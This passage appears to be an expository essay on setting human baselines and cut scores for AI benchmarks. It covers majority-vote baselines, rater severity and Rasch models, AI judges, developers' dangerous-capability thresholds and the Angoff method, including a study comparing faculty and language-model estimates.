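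A majority vote usually sets a higher standard than the average individual. Suppose five people each have a 70 percent chance of answering a two-option question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

If five people each have an independent 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time, and at least one person will be right 99.8 percent of the time (1 − 0.3⁵). The same five people could therefore provide a baseline of 70, 84 or almost 100 percent, depending on the scoring rule. A model that scores 80 percent would beat the average individual but lose to the majority.

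The same calculation applies to five independent attempts by one model. If a developer counts a question as solved when any of the five attempts is right, but scores people on a single answer, a model no better than those people would appear to lead by 30 points. Counting the best attempt makes sense for work that is easy to check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. When nobody can tell which of the five answers is right, the score describes a result that no user would get.

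Shared errors reduce the gain from voting. In the extreme case, all five people know the same 70 percent of the answers and make the same mistakes on the rest, so the majority also scores 70 percent. Milder overlap can have the same effect. Suppose each person has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly on half of the items and a 45 percent chance on the other half, perhaps because those images are misleading. The majority is right on nearly all of the easy items but only 41 percent of the misleading ones, so it scores about 70 percent, the same as the individual average.

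Kang and colleagues' participants tended to get the same items wrong. About six people answered each item under guided search. If each had had the same 81 percent chance of answering correctly on every item, about 28 percent of groups would have been unanimous. The actual figure was 45 percent, because some items were easy for almost everyone and others were hard. Researchers who want a majority baseline should therefore count the votes instead of calculating the result from individual accuracy.

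### Strict and lenient raters

Scores on open-ended answers also vary because raters differ in severity, the tendency to give lower marks than other raters would give to the same work.

*L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate of how much raters can differ. The benchmark tests how well AI systems help with language teaching, from planning courses to giving feedback. To check its quality, 221 practitioners in 45 countries, most of them teachers, gave 1,447 ratings of 474 items. They used a five-point scale to rate how realistic each task was and how suitable its marking criteria were. Stable differences between raters accounted for 27 percent of the variance in the first set of ratings and 33 percent in the second.

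For the realism ratings, the variance between raters was 0.158. This is a standard deviation of 0.40, so a rater one standard deviation stricter than average gives ratings about 0.4 points lower. With the typical three raters per item, differences in severity alone give an item's average a standard error of about 0.40/√3, or 0.23 points. The remaining variance also includes random error, so Edgell and colleagues are too generous in regarding it as evidence that the practitioners were responding to a shared idea of quality.

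### How examiners correct for severity

The simplest remedy for differences in rater severity is double marking, in which two raters mark each answer independently and examiners average the results. If the raters come from a group like Edgell and colleagues', averaging two raters' marks reduces the typical effect of severity from 0.40 to 0.28 points, though it can't help much when both raters are strict.

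Blind marking addresses bias for or against particular authors. It is especially useful in comparisons with AI because raters may have strong opinions about machine-written work. Edgell and colleagues showed practitioners two answers to the same L2-Bench task, one from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one the benchmark's reference answer, without saying which was which. The practitioners preferred the reference answer in 51.3 percent of 1,402 comparisons, barely above chance. This does not show that the model matches a teacher, because AI systems drafted the reference answers before experts revised them. L2-Bench has no baseline of people doing the tasks themselves.

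The practitioners also marked some reference answers without knowing what they were, and found that they met only 80.9 percent of the criteria. A perfect score on a marking scheme is therefore a poor substitute for a human baseline, since even expert-approved answers may fall well short of it.

Many-facet Rasch models, which Linacre introduced in 1989, correct for severity statistically. They add the rater to the person and the item in the ordinary Rasch model. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formula as

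log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − λ − τ_k

Here P_k is the chance that the rater gives mark k, θ is the test taker's ability, δ is the item's difficulty, λ is the rater's severity, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up from mark k − 1 to mark k. In the simplest case, the only marks are pass and fail and τ is zero. A person with an ability of 1 who answers an item of difficulty 0 then has a 73 percent chance of passing with an average rater (λ = 0). The chance falls to 50 percent with a strict rater (λ = 1) and rises to 88 percent with a lenient one (λ = −1). Examiners estimate each rater's severity from the actual marks, and can then work out what mark an average rater would probably have given.

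Statistical adjustment for rater strictness works only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one rater marks all the human answers and another marks all the models' answers, no statistical method can distinguish a strict second rater from weak model answers. Each rater should therefore mark some of both, including some answers that other raters also mark.

A rater's severity may also drift over time or depend on whose work is being marked. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the usual models assume a rater is equally severe with everyone. A rater who marks AI writing more harshly because they dislike its style would violate this assumption. *Rating the Raters* (2026) treats a poor fit between the statistical model and the data as information about the raters, the items or the quality being measured, not as a reason to adjust the model. For example, examiners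 might look more closely at a rater whose marks the model predicts badly.

### AI systems as raters

Many developers now use AI models to mark open-ended answers, and these models vary in severity too. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate many-facet Rasch models to human and AI raters of text summaries, and checks how far the predicted ratings are from the real ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam with a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient model marked 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest marked 189 points below them. Yet every model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation measures how similarly two raters rank essays and doesn't show whether one is much stricter.

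Having the same AI model mark an essay several times made its marks more consistent but did not remove this bias. Adjusting its marks using a sample of human-marked essays worked better. With a pass mark of 600, one strict model failed 56 percent of all the essays even though their human marks were high enough to pass. Sunkavalli cut this to 10 percent by adjusting the model's marks using 100 human-marked essays, but another 16 percent then passed when they should have failed. Updates can also change how strictly a model marks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, so researchers who mark people's answers with one version and a model's answers with the next could create a large gap where none exists.

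Li and colleagues avoided that problem by having the same two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mark everyone's answers to the 100 questions. They used the same marking scheme throughout and did not tell either model who had written an answer.

| Whose answers | GPT-5.5's marks | Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks |
|---|---|---|
| PhD participants | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Undergraduates | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.2% | 44.2% |
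| Grok 4.3 | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Gemini scored the PhD participants 3.7 points higher than GPT-5.5 did, but it scored Claude only 1 point higher and Grok lower. The PhD participants therefore led Claude by 3.6 points in Gemini's scoring and by 0.9 in GPT-5.5's. A single severity correction for each rater would not remove this discrepancy, because the difference between the raters depends on whose answers they are marking.

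Two experts checked the automated marking by re-marking about a fifth of Claude's answers on the full benchmark. For 98 percent of these answers, the average of the two AI marks was within half a point of the experts' average on the 0-to-3 scale. This is good evidence that the automated marking is accurate for Claude's answers, but the experts did not re-mark any answers from the human participants, who may write more tersely or explain their reasoning differently. If experts marked a mix of human and AI answers without knowing which was which, they could test whether the PhD participants' small lead comes from better answers or from the way the AI raters marked them.

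## Describing expert level before putting a number on it

A well-run human baseline shows how a model compares with the people who took the test, but not whether the model or any of those people perform at expert level. That depends on what an expert should be able to do, which examiners describe in words before they choose a cut score.

### Why the description comes first

School testing in the US shows what can happen otherwise. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required all pupils to be "proficient" by 2014 but left each state to define the word. *A Guide to Understanding and Developing Performance Level Descriptors* (Perie, 2007) quotes another specialist's conclusion that "proficient" had become "a meaningless designation". Most of the debate was about whether states' cut scores were too lenient or too strict, but their definitions also differed. A state that defines "proficient"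 as "partial success on challenging content" should have a different cut score from one that defines it as "mastery of grade-level subject material".

In *Standard Setting*, Kaftandjieva (2004) separates content standards, which list what people should know and be able to do, from performance standards, which define "how good is good enough." MMLU's list of 57 subjects is a content standard because it shows which subjects a composite expert should know, but not how well.

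Some states wrote their descriptions only after setting the cut scores, by looking at which questions pupils did well on. Perie objects that the questions on the test then determine the policy, when the policy should come first. A developer would make the same mistake if it saw a model score 82 percent and then decided that expert level starts at 80.

### Four meanings of "expert level"

Calling a model expert-level could mean that it is just good enough to practice, typical of practitioners, among the best of them, or better than any practitioner tested. A model can meet some of these standards and miss others, as GPT-4 did on the bar exam. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, gives another example. It compares Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from the "leading edge" of the US job market for machine learning in biology. The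 task was to predict measurements for RNA sequences and design new sequences that would score well.

| Meaning of "expert level" | GPT-4 on the bar exam | Claude Mythos 5.1 on RNA sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Just good enough to practice | Yes, above every pass mark | Unknown, as the task has no pass mark |
| Typical of practitioners | Narrowly missed, at about the 45th to 48th percentile of people who passed | Yes |
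| Among the best | No | Yes for prediction, above the 90th percentile |
| Better than any practitioner tested | No | Not claimed for its average, but one of eight attempts beat the top person's prediction score |

(People who have just passed the bar exam are new lawyers, so GPT-4 might rank differently among experienced ones.)

A model can reach the highest of the four meanings of expert level without reaching the lowest. Anthropic reports that recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research. Yet it found that Mythos 5.1 "does not seem close to being able to substitute for" its own researchers and engineers. Being good enough to practice is a criterion-referenced standard, and it can include skills that the tests don't cover. The other three are norm-referenced, so they show only how a model ranks on the tasks it was given.

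In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A percentile is clearer than "expert level", but someone would still have to rank the professionals in each occupation. The standard would also rise if the professionals improved, perhaps by using AI.

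### How examiners write a level description

Perie recommends three steps. Policymakers first decide how many levels they need and name them. They then define each level in one or two sentences that apply to every subject. Finally, subject specialists expand these definitions into detailed descriptions for each test. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US school survey, "proficient" means "solid academic performance" in any subject. In fourth-grade mathematics, this includes using whole numbers to estimate, compute and judge whether a result is reasonable.

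Fewer levels are usually better, because with more than four it becomes hard to describe meaningful differences between them. Each cut score also needs questions that distinguish people just above it from people just below it, so a test with many cut scores has fewer useful questions for each.

The names of levels can also mislead. Perie passes on advice to avoid normative terms, such as "average", and to avoid terms that suggest movement, such as "emerging", because they fit everyone in a level and so make its boundary harder to see. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scale has a level called "Emerging". Neutral names such as "Level 3" avoid the associations of a word like "expert".

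The detailed description should cover skills, not particular questions, because examiners replace questions regularly. It is best to write the description first, so that the questions can test those skills. Specialists may also find that an existing scale doesn't suit their purpose. In *Setting standards for a diagnostic test of aviation English for student pilots*, researchers worked with six specialists to describe levels of English for people about to start flight training. They found that the international aviation scale was too coarse to distinguish these beginners and left out some of what the specialists valued.

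### The borderline expert

A cut score marks the bottom of a level, so the judges have to imagine a borderline expert, someone who only just meets the description of expert level. Licensing bodies often call the equivalent person a minimally qualified candidate.

*Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) suggests several ways to make the description of the borderline candidate more concrete. A panel can start with the entry requirements for the exam, since even the weakest candidate has met them. It can describe an unqualified candidate and a highly qualified one, then work out how the borderline candidate differs from each. It can also list the tasks that a newly certified person does without supervision and those that employers would not yet trust them with.

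The panel should agree on this description before judging any items. Suppose three judges picture a recent graduate and think that person would score 60 percent, while two picture a specialist with ten years of experience and expect 80. The average is

(3 × 60 + 2 × 80) / 5 = 68

No one on the panel supports a cut score of 68. Adding more judges who split the same way would reduce the standard error, but the judges would still have two different people in mind. Perie cites a study from 2000 in which panels recommended a wider range of cut scores when the borderline student was poorly defined.

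### A sample description for medical translation

Suppose a panel wants to set a cut score for expert medical translation. Its description of the borderline expert might contain the following clauses.

| The borderline expert... | Could a benchmark test this? |
|---|---|
| translates a hospital discharge letter without changing a dose, a drug name or a "not" | Yes, because raters can check each detail |
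| uses the terms that clinicians in the target country use | Yes, if clinicians from that country help with the marking |
| makes a leaflet clear to patients without medical training | Partly, by asking such readers questions about the translation |
| notices when the original is ambiguous or seems wrong, and asks about it | Partly, by planting errors, although people who expect errors look harder for them |
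| may still need a colleague's help with rare diseases, and seeks it | Partly, since a test can show where accuracy drops but not what the translator would do at work |
| keeps patients' records confidential and corrects mistakes discovered after delivery | No, because this requires evidence of conduct over time |

The clause about rare diseases is there to stop judges from imagining someone too accomplished. A vaguer clause, such as "has an excellent command of medical language", would not help much because judges could disagree about who meets it.

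If a benchmark covers only the first two clauses, a cut score on it can support the claim that a model translates medical texts accurately, but calling the model an expert medical translator would require separate evidence on the remaining clauses.

### Who should sit on the panel

Zieky and Perie report that research supports panels of 10 to 15 judges, who usually need at least two days. A panel of 13 would therefore usually need at least 26 person-days for a single test.

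The mix of judges matters as much as the number. Fabrey and colleagues recommend including recently qualified practitioners, experienced ones and educators. Recently qualified practitioners tend to have more realistic expectations of a beginner than experienced ones, who may have forgotten how little they knew when they started. The panel should also reflect the profession in characteristics such as gender, age, region and type of workplace.

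Training covers the purpose of the exercise, the description of the borderline person and how the judges' ratings will become a cut score. In a common procedure, judges practice on three to ten questions until their estimates fall within about 20 or 30 percentage points of one another. A testing specialist leads the discussion and makes sure no one dominates it.

People who sell preparation courses for an exam, or who are about to take it, have an obvious conflict of interest and shouldn't help set its pass mark. Teachers may prefer a low pass mark if their employers judge them by their students' results. Established practitioners may "set the bar too high", which would limit competition. With AI, a developer's employees might favor a low cut score if the company wants to advertise expert performance, and a high one if crossing it would trigger expensive safeguards. Professionals who fear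 that a model will replace them have a reason to favor a high cut score. A panel can include people with such interests, but they should declare them, and the interests shouldn't all favor a high score or all favor a low one.

### When clinicians judge a language test

Language testers have had to decide whether experts in language or experts in the job should set the standard. The Occupational English Test (OET) assesses the English of health professionals who trained abroad and want to work in countries such as Australia. Its raters are trained language teachers, but hospitals need to know whether a nurse can communicate safely with patients.

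In *Interrogating the construct of communicative competence in language assessment contexts*, Elder, McNamara and colleagues describe research on "indigenous" criteria, the criteria that people in a field already use to judge one another. In one study, physicists commenting on rehearsals of conference talks paid little attention to the language errors of non-native speakers. In another, an airline captain questioned the value of fluency in an emergency, when pilots have to stop and think before they speak.

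For the OET, John Pill studied how medical educators gave feedback on trainees' consultations. He proposed keeping four language criteria and adding two that reflected what the educators valued: awareness of the patient, and efficient gathering and giving of information. One educator, for example, suggested a gentler way to ask a patient about self-harm, even though the doctor's original question was in good English.

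Pill and McNamara (2016), in *How much is enough?*, then asked 13 doctors, 18 nurses and 8 physiotherapists to set standards for their own professions. The panelists listened to about 25 recordings of role-played consultations and, imagining that they were supervising the speaker in an entry-level job, rated each on a seven-step scale from "unsatisfactory" to "strong". The researchers found the pass mark by averaging the scores that language raters had given to the recordings panelists placed between "not yet competent" and "competent".

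They compared the old and new systems on 30 test takers from each profession.

| Profession | Passes, old system | Passes, new system | Top grades, old system | Top grades, new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Nurses | 15 | 13 | 2 | 10 |
| Physiotherapists | 23 | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The new system was stricter at the pass mark for doctors and nurses but more lenient at the top for everyone. Its marking criteria had also changed, so the clinicians' cut scores may explain only part of the difference. TIRF (2018), a foundation for research on English teaching, describes another OET study in which subject-matter experts set a stricter standard than the existing one.

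Clinicians and language raters mostly agreed on who communicated better. Their rankings clearly differed for only 4 of the 26 doctors, 6 of the 25 nurses and 3 of the 24 physiotherapists. The choice of judges therefore seems to have affected the cut score more than the ranking. In an earlier study, doctors who used the language raters' scale were, if anything, slightly more lenient than the raters, but they were not asked to decide who was ready for work.

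Pill and McNamara didn't ask their panels to agree on what counted as a minimally competent performance, because they wanted to capture differences of opinion. This was reasonable because the panelists were judging recordings of real people. Judges who have to predict how an imagined person would answer a question need an agreed description of that person, because they have nothing else to base their estimates on.

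Alan Davies, who defended the native speaker as an ideal, was skeptical about relying on people without training in linguistics. "Are they thinking straight?" he asked. Elder and colleagues reply that linguists have unexamined assumptions of their own. But Davies had a point, because job experts can find it hard to judge one skill in isolation. Pill and McNamara told their panelists to ignore clinical knowledge, but it isn't clear how well the panelists did so. A panel for an AI benchmark could reduce this problem by having practitioners set the standard and testing specialists check that the judgments cover only what the benchmark measures.

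### The thresholds AI developers use

AI developers compare models with experts when they assess whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, both published in September 2026, derive their thresholds in several ways.

| Developer and test | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, virology questions | 22.1% | Average of the experts tested |
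| OpenAI, same virology test | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 experts |
| OpenAI, published laboratory procedures | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists |
| OpenAI, unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts |
| OpenAI, hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | Consensus of experts, using their most common answers |
| Anthropic, long virology tasks | 0.80 | No reason given |
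| OpenAI, predicting protein function | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts |

A model that scored 25 percent on the virology test would be above Anthropic's threshold and below OpenAI's. Astra and Mythos 5.1 both scored over 55 percent, so the choice of threshold made no difference for them. It can matter on other tests, such as one of the long tasks, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81, barely above the round-number threshold of 0.80.

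The percentiles are also less precise than they look. If a model just reaches the 80th percentile of 12 randomly chosen experts, the Wilson interval for its percentile among all such experts runs from about the 52nd to the 94th. With 36 experts, it still runs from about the 64th to the 90th.

Scoring rules can also decide whether a model crosses the threshold. On the test of hands-on knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, well below the threshold. But it refused many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate. This raised the score to 90 percent, above the threshold.

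Both companies first described a standard in words. OpenAI's "High" level applies to models that can give "meaningful assistance" to novices in creating known severe threats. Anthropic has a similar level for models that significantly help people with basic technical training, and a higher one for models that can replace scarce specialists. But these standards describe what a person could do with a model's help, while most of the thresholds are based on how experts score on a test. Neither card explains why a model would become useful to a novice at the average or the 80th percentile.

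Anthropic applies its written standard more directly by asking specialists to rate the model's help. On its scale from 0 to 4, a 3 means the help is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to consulting a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Experts can evidently disagree even when the levels are written down, and a panel that discussed the borderline case beforehand might have found out why.

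The companies don't use these thresholds as pass marks. OpenAI calls its thresholds "indicative" and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High after it crossed three of the four. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and gives weight to the specialists' reports. A low threshold is also the cautious choice because it triggers a closer look or stronger safeguards sooner. Anthropic's 22.1 percent is a sensible warning level, but it would be a weak basis for advertising a model as an expert virologist.

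It would also help if developers stated in advance which results would change their minds. Reed and colleagues found no such concrete conditions in the three 2025 reports they examined. OpenAI now says that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion about Astra, but it has not said what those studies would have to find.

OpenAI's survey of 14 experts is the closest equivalent to a standard-setting panel in either card. The company used it to help set thresholds for several newer tests and admits that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". It doesn't report what it asked the experts or how much their answers differed, so readers can't calculate a standard error for the result.

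## Setting a cut score question by question with the Angoff method

After a panel has described the borderline expert, judges using the Angoff method estimate that person's chance of answering each question correctly. They add up these chances to estimate how many questions the person would get right. Angoff mentioned this version only in a footnote, as "a slight variation". In the main text, he suggested that judges decide whether a "minimally acceptable person" could answer each question.

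### How a panel works through a test

Cizek notes that judges often take a version of the test and receive their scores before they estimate anything. This gives them some idea of how hard the questions are for someone without the answer key.

Each judge then works alone. According to *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006), judges are most typically asked to imagine 100 people who only just meet the standard and estimate what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. A judge who writes 100 because every expert *should* know the answer is describing an ideal expert rather than a borderline one.

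In most modern versions, known as "modified Angoff", the judges make two or more rounds of estimates. Between rounds they compare and discuss their ratings, and they often see how real test takers did on each question. The resulting cut score is provisional. Zieky and Perie explain that policymakers may adjust it, for example if they would rather pass a doubtful candidate than fail one who deserves to pass.

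### From estimates to a cut score

The cut score is the sum, over all items, of the judges' average estimates:

C = Σᵢ (1/J) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is judge j's estimate for item i, and J is the number of judges. Suppose a test has five items, and the judges' average estimates are 0.90, 0.75, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.35. The cut score is

0.90 + 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.35 = 3.10

or 62 percent. Nobody can answer 3.10 questions correctly, so a test taker would need four out of five, which is 80 percent. On a test of 100 items with the same average estimate, the pass mark would be 62.

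Adding up one judge's estimates gives that judge's own cut score. If four judges have cut scores of 54, 60, 63 and 71 percent, their average is 62 and their standard deviation is about 7.1 points. The standard error of the panel's cut score is therefore

7.1 / √4 ≈ 3.5 points

The 7.1 points is a standard deviation, which measures how much individual judges differ, but Ricker treats it as the standard error, which measures how uncertain their average is. The actual standard error is smaller, but with only four judges, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average still runs from about 51 to 73 percent.

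### What the standard error leaves out

The formula assumes that the judges' opinions are independent, which is hard to defend once the judges have discussed the items. Cizek reproduces the ratings that 13 judges gave to 10 items over two rounds. The judges' individual cut scores were closer together in the second round than in the first.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's cut score | 72.6% | 73.8% |
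| Lowest and highest judge | 57% and 82% | 63% and 79% |
| Standard deviation | 6.9 points | 4.7 points |
| Standard error by the usual formula | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

The standard error fell by about a third, but this doesn't show that the second cut score was more accurate. The judges may have corrected one another's mistakes, or the outliers may have given in to the majority. Some specialists therefore reject the standard error formula for later rounds. Ricker mentions the counterargument that shared training makes judges dependent from the start, but that is a reason to distrust the formula in every round. Publishing the estimates from each round would at least show readers how much the discussion changed them.

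The standard error also does not reflect any mistake that the judges share. If all four judges in the example picture someone too accomplished, their estimates could all be ten points too high and the standard error would still be 3.5. It also excludes the effect of choosing a different method and the chance error in the score of the person or model being tested.

### Yes-or-no judgments and partial marks

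Angoff's original yes-or-no question is easier to answer, but it can distort the cut score. Suppose a borderline expert has a 70 percent chance of answering each item correctly. The percentage version gives a cut score of 70 percent. If judges say "yes" whenever the chance is above half, the yes-or-no version gives 100 percent. If the chance is 30 percent on each item, the yes-or-no version gives zero. The distortion is normally much smaller because tests usually mix easy and hard items, and judges disagree about the ones in the middle.

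Ricker reviews two comparisons of the percentage and yes-or-no versions of the Angoff method. In 1997, James Impara and Barbara Plake found that the two versions produced essentially the same cut score, but their panel had used the percentage version immediately before the yes-or-no version. In 2002, Chinn and Hertz gave the two versions to separate groups of judges. Judges found the yes-or-no version easier, but its cut scores were less stable between rounds and depended more on the data the judges saw.

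Another variant suits tasks with partial marks. Judges estimate the average mark that borderline experts would get on each task, such as 1.8 out of 3, and can give more weight to important tasks. This would work for many AI benchmarks with open-ended answers.

### How well judges estimate the chances

The Angoff method depends on judges being able to predict how borderline people will do. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested this with 26 sixth-grade teachers, who had 724 students between them. The teachers estimated how their own students would perform on a 50-item district-wide science test. Their estimates were more accurate for the whole group than for the borderline students, but weren't highly accurate for either.

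This result is troubling because the teachers had an advantage over most panels. They were predicting how their own students would perform, whereas a panel usually has to imagine the borderline person. Impara and Plake point out that if panelists can't estimate performance on the items, the validity of the resulting standard is in question.

Other studies are more encouraging. Ricker reports that Goodwin found an average difference of only 0.03 between judges' estimates and the actual success rates of borderline test takers. If all the errors went in the same direction, a difference of that size would move the cut score on a 50-question test by 1.5 questions. Plake and Impara reported similarly good results in 2001 and suggested that the teachers in their earlier study had lacked training and practice. That is plausible, but it means each panel's accuracy needs to be checked.

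A cut score can be fairly accurate even when the estimates for individual items are not. Suppose the panel's estimates for 100 items are each off by about 15 percentage points, in random directions. Most of the errors cancel out, and the cut score is typically off by only 1.5 points. But if every estimate is 5 points too high, so is the cut score, regardless of how many items the test has. The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) identifies this build-up of constant errors as a major concern.

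### The dispute over American school standards

The best-known criticism of the method concerns the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US school survey whose levels include "proficient". Its governing board used a modified Angoff method to set cut scores in 1992. Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993) evaluated these cut scores for the National Academy of Education in *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement*, using four field studies that each involved more than 1,000 students. They concluded that the cut scores were unreasonably high and recommended that the board stop using the method.

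Their report called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed" because it relies on judgments that are "virtually impossible to make". The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) quotes a later version of this objection by Edward Haertel. Judges have to work out what skills a question requires, compare them with the skills of an imaginary group and turn the comparison into a percentage. Real students don't have exactly the mix of skills described for that group, so even long teaching experience may not help.

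Mark Reckase, who had helped run the exercises, replied that people do complex tasks every day and that complexity only affects how much training they need. The panelists had relevant experience and extensive training, and were confident that they had done the job well. Reckase was right that a difficult task isn't necessarily impossible, but the panelists' confidence is weak evidence that their judgments were accurate.

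High cut scores don't prove that the judges estimated badly, because they may have wanted a demanding standard. The National Research Council reports that cut scores varied with the type and difficulty of the items, which is stronger evidence of bad estimates. A borderline student has one level of ability, so easy and hard items should lead to the same cut score on the ability scale.

Biased estimates can break this link. Under the Rasch model, as in the earlier example, a borderline student with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27 percent chance on an item of difficulty 2. If judges exaggerate the difference and estimate 80 and 20 percent, the easy item implies an ability of about 1.4 and the hard one an ability of about 0.6. A test of easy items would then produce a stricter standard than a test of hard ones, even with the same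 judges and the same description. If judges instead avoid extreme estimates and choose 65 and 35 percent, the hard items produce the stricter standard.

The National Research Council agreed in 1999 that the process was fundamentally flawed. It noted that the governing board itself had rejected the panels' results for the 1996 science test, on which almost no students reached the "advanced" level. The board replaced many of the cut scores using its own judgment, then had science educators write new descriptions to match, which reversed the proper order.

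The board nevertheless called the Angoff method "state of the art" because other test developers used it, and planned to keep it until someone identified a better one, according to Education Week's *NAGB Will Keep Achievement Levels* (1999). Popularity doesn't show that a method is accurate, but the lack of a proven alternative was a reasonable argument for keeping it, and even the National Research Council admitted that none existed.

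The board switched to another method for its 2005 mathematics test for twelfth-graders, partly because the Angoff method didn't suit some newer types of question. Licensing and certification bodies still use the Angoff method widely. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, used item response theory to look for bias in Angoff ratings from a pilot study for the 2005 test. Some judges' biases could have greatly changed the percentage of students above their cut scores. The effect was small for whole panels, except at the lowest of the three cut scores. Bias was more of a concern in the early rounds, which gives some support for letting judges revise their estimates.

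### What feedback data do to judgments

Judges usually revise their estimates after seeing data on how real people performed. In a 1990 study that Ricker describes, information about item difficulty brought judges' estimates closer to the actual difficulties and to one another. In another, from 1988, judges used such data only about a quarter of the time and changed their estimates relatively little. They tended to change their estimates for items they had first rated as very easy or very hard.

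These findings suggest that showing judges data can correct extreme errors without determining all of their estimates. But if judges see the real success rates and move their estimates towards them, the closer match doesn't test whether they can predict performance. Ricker warns that high agreement may reflect the data and discussion more than the judges' own expectations. If judges simply copied the success rates, the cut score would be the average score of whoever took the test, which is a norm-referenced standard.

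The most relevant data come from people close to the borderline, because average success rates include much stronger and weaker test takers. For an AI benchmark, a panel could use results from a human baseline if enough people of roughly borderline ability took part. Judges shouldn't see AI models' scores, because the cut score would then partly depend on the systems it is supposed to evaluate.

### Very hard items and items that models failed

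Some benchmark developers keep only questions that are very hard for people or that current models get wrong. Either choice makes the Angoff method harder to use.

If a borderline expert has a 10 percent chance of answering each of 100 open-ended questions correctly, the cut score should be 10. The National Research Council warned that judges may underestimate low probabilities. If they estimate 5 percent, the cut score will be 5, and a model that scores 7 will pass even though it does worse than the borderline expert. If judges are reluctant to give such low estimates and choose 20 percent, the cut score will be 20, twice what it should be. An error of 5 or 10 points matters much more here than on a test with a cut score of 62.

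On multiple-choice questions, judges also have to account for guessing. If only 5 percent of borderline experts know an answer and the rest guess among four options, about 29 percent will answer correctly, so a judge who writes down 5 percent has estimated too low. Even with accurate estimates, a cut score of 29 out of 100 is hardly useful, because someone who guesses every answer has roughly a one-in-five chance of reaching it.

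It may also be hard to find judges who understand all the questions. A panel of 15 could divide a five-field benchmark, with three judges per field. If the cut scores from one field's judges had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, the standard error for that field's cut score would be 4.1 points. Adding up the five fields' cut scores would also recreate MMLU's composite expert.

Questions that models fail, such as some visual puzzles, can be ones that many people solve, so judges who assume that questions hard for AI are also hard for experts would set the cut score too low. Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and a model correctly answers 80 percent of the other 950. If developers keep only the questions it appears to fail, they will have 190 sound questions and up to 50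 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions could rise from 5 percent to as much as about 21 percent.

Experts would also lose marks on the faulty questions, often because they know the right answer and the key is wrong. The judges should therefore try the questions before seeing the key, and help remove the faulty ones before making any estimates. Developers should also test a sample of borderline experts, because judges have little experience of how people perform on such unusual questions.

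### Ten faculty members and five language models

Human panels are expensive, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could make the estimates instead. Kassab (2026), in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*, tested this on a 120-question basic medical sciences exam taken by 73 second-year students at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates.

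Ten faculty members received two hours of training, including practice on five other questions. They then rated every question independently, with no group discussion. The five models were versions of GPT, Grok, DeepSeek, MedGemma and Claude. (The paper calls the GPT model both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.) The models received the training slides, the questions and the correct answers. Both groups also received the students' previous grade averages.

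| | Ten faculty members | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut score | 69.1% | 68.9% |
| Lowest and highest individual cut score | 59.2% and 81.2% | 66.2% and 72.2% |
| Variance due to differences between questions | 18.4% | 46.9% |
| Variance due to overall strictness or leniency | 16.4% | 2.6% |
| Variance due to disagreement about particular questions, plus random error | 65.3% | 50.5% |
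| Correlation with students' actual success rates | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The difference between the averages was not statistically significant (p = .79). Questions accounted for a larger share of the variance in the models' estimates, so the models agreed more about which questions were easy or hard. Their estimates also correlated somewhat more strongly with the actual success rates, but the researchers didn't test whether this difference could be due to chance. The success rates also came from all 73 students, not just the borderline ones.

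Kassab and the other researchers lowered both cut scores by one standard error of measurement, to allow for chance error in students' scores. The adjusted cut scores were 64.67 and 64.48 percent. Both require 78 correct answers out of 120, so the same 52 students passed under each. This agreement follows directly from the similar averages, so it is not strong additional evidence.

### Why similar averages don't make models a substitute

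Two sets of estimates can have the same average but disagree on every question. If a panel estimates 90 and 50 percent for two questions and a model estimates 50 and 90, both average 70 percent. The model's cut score would be right for this test but wrong if examiners later dropped one of the questions.

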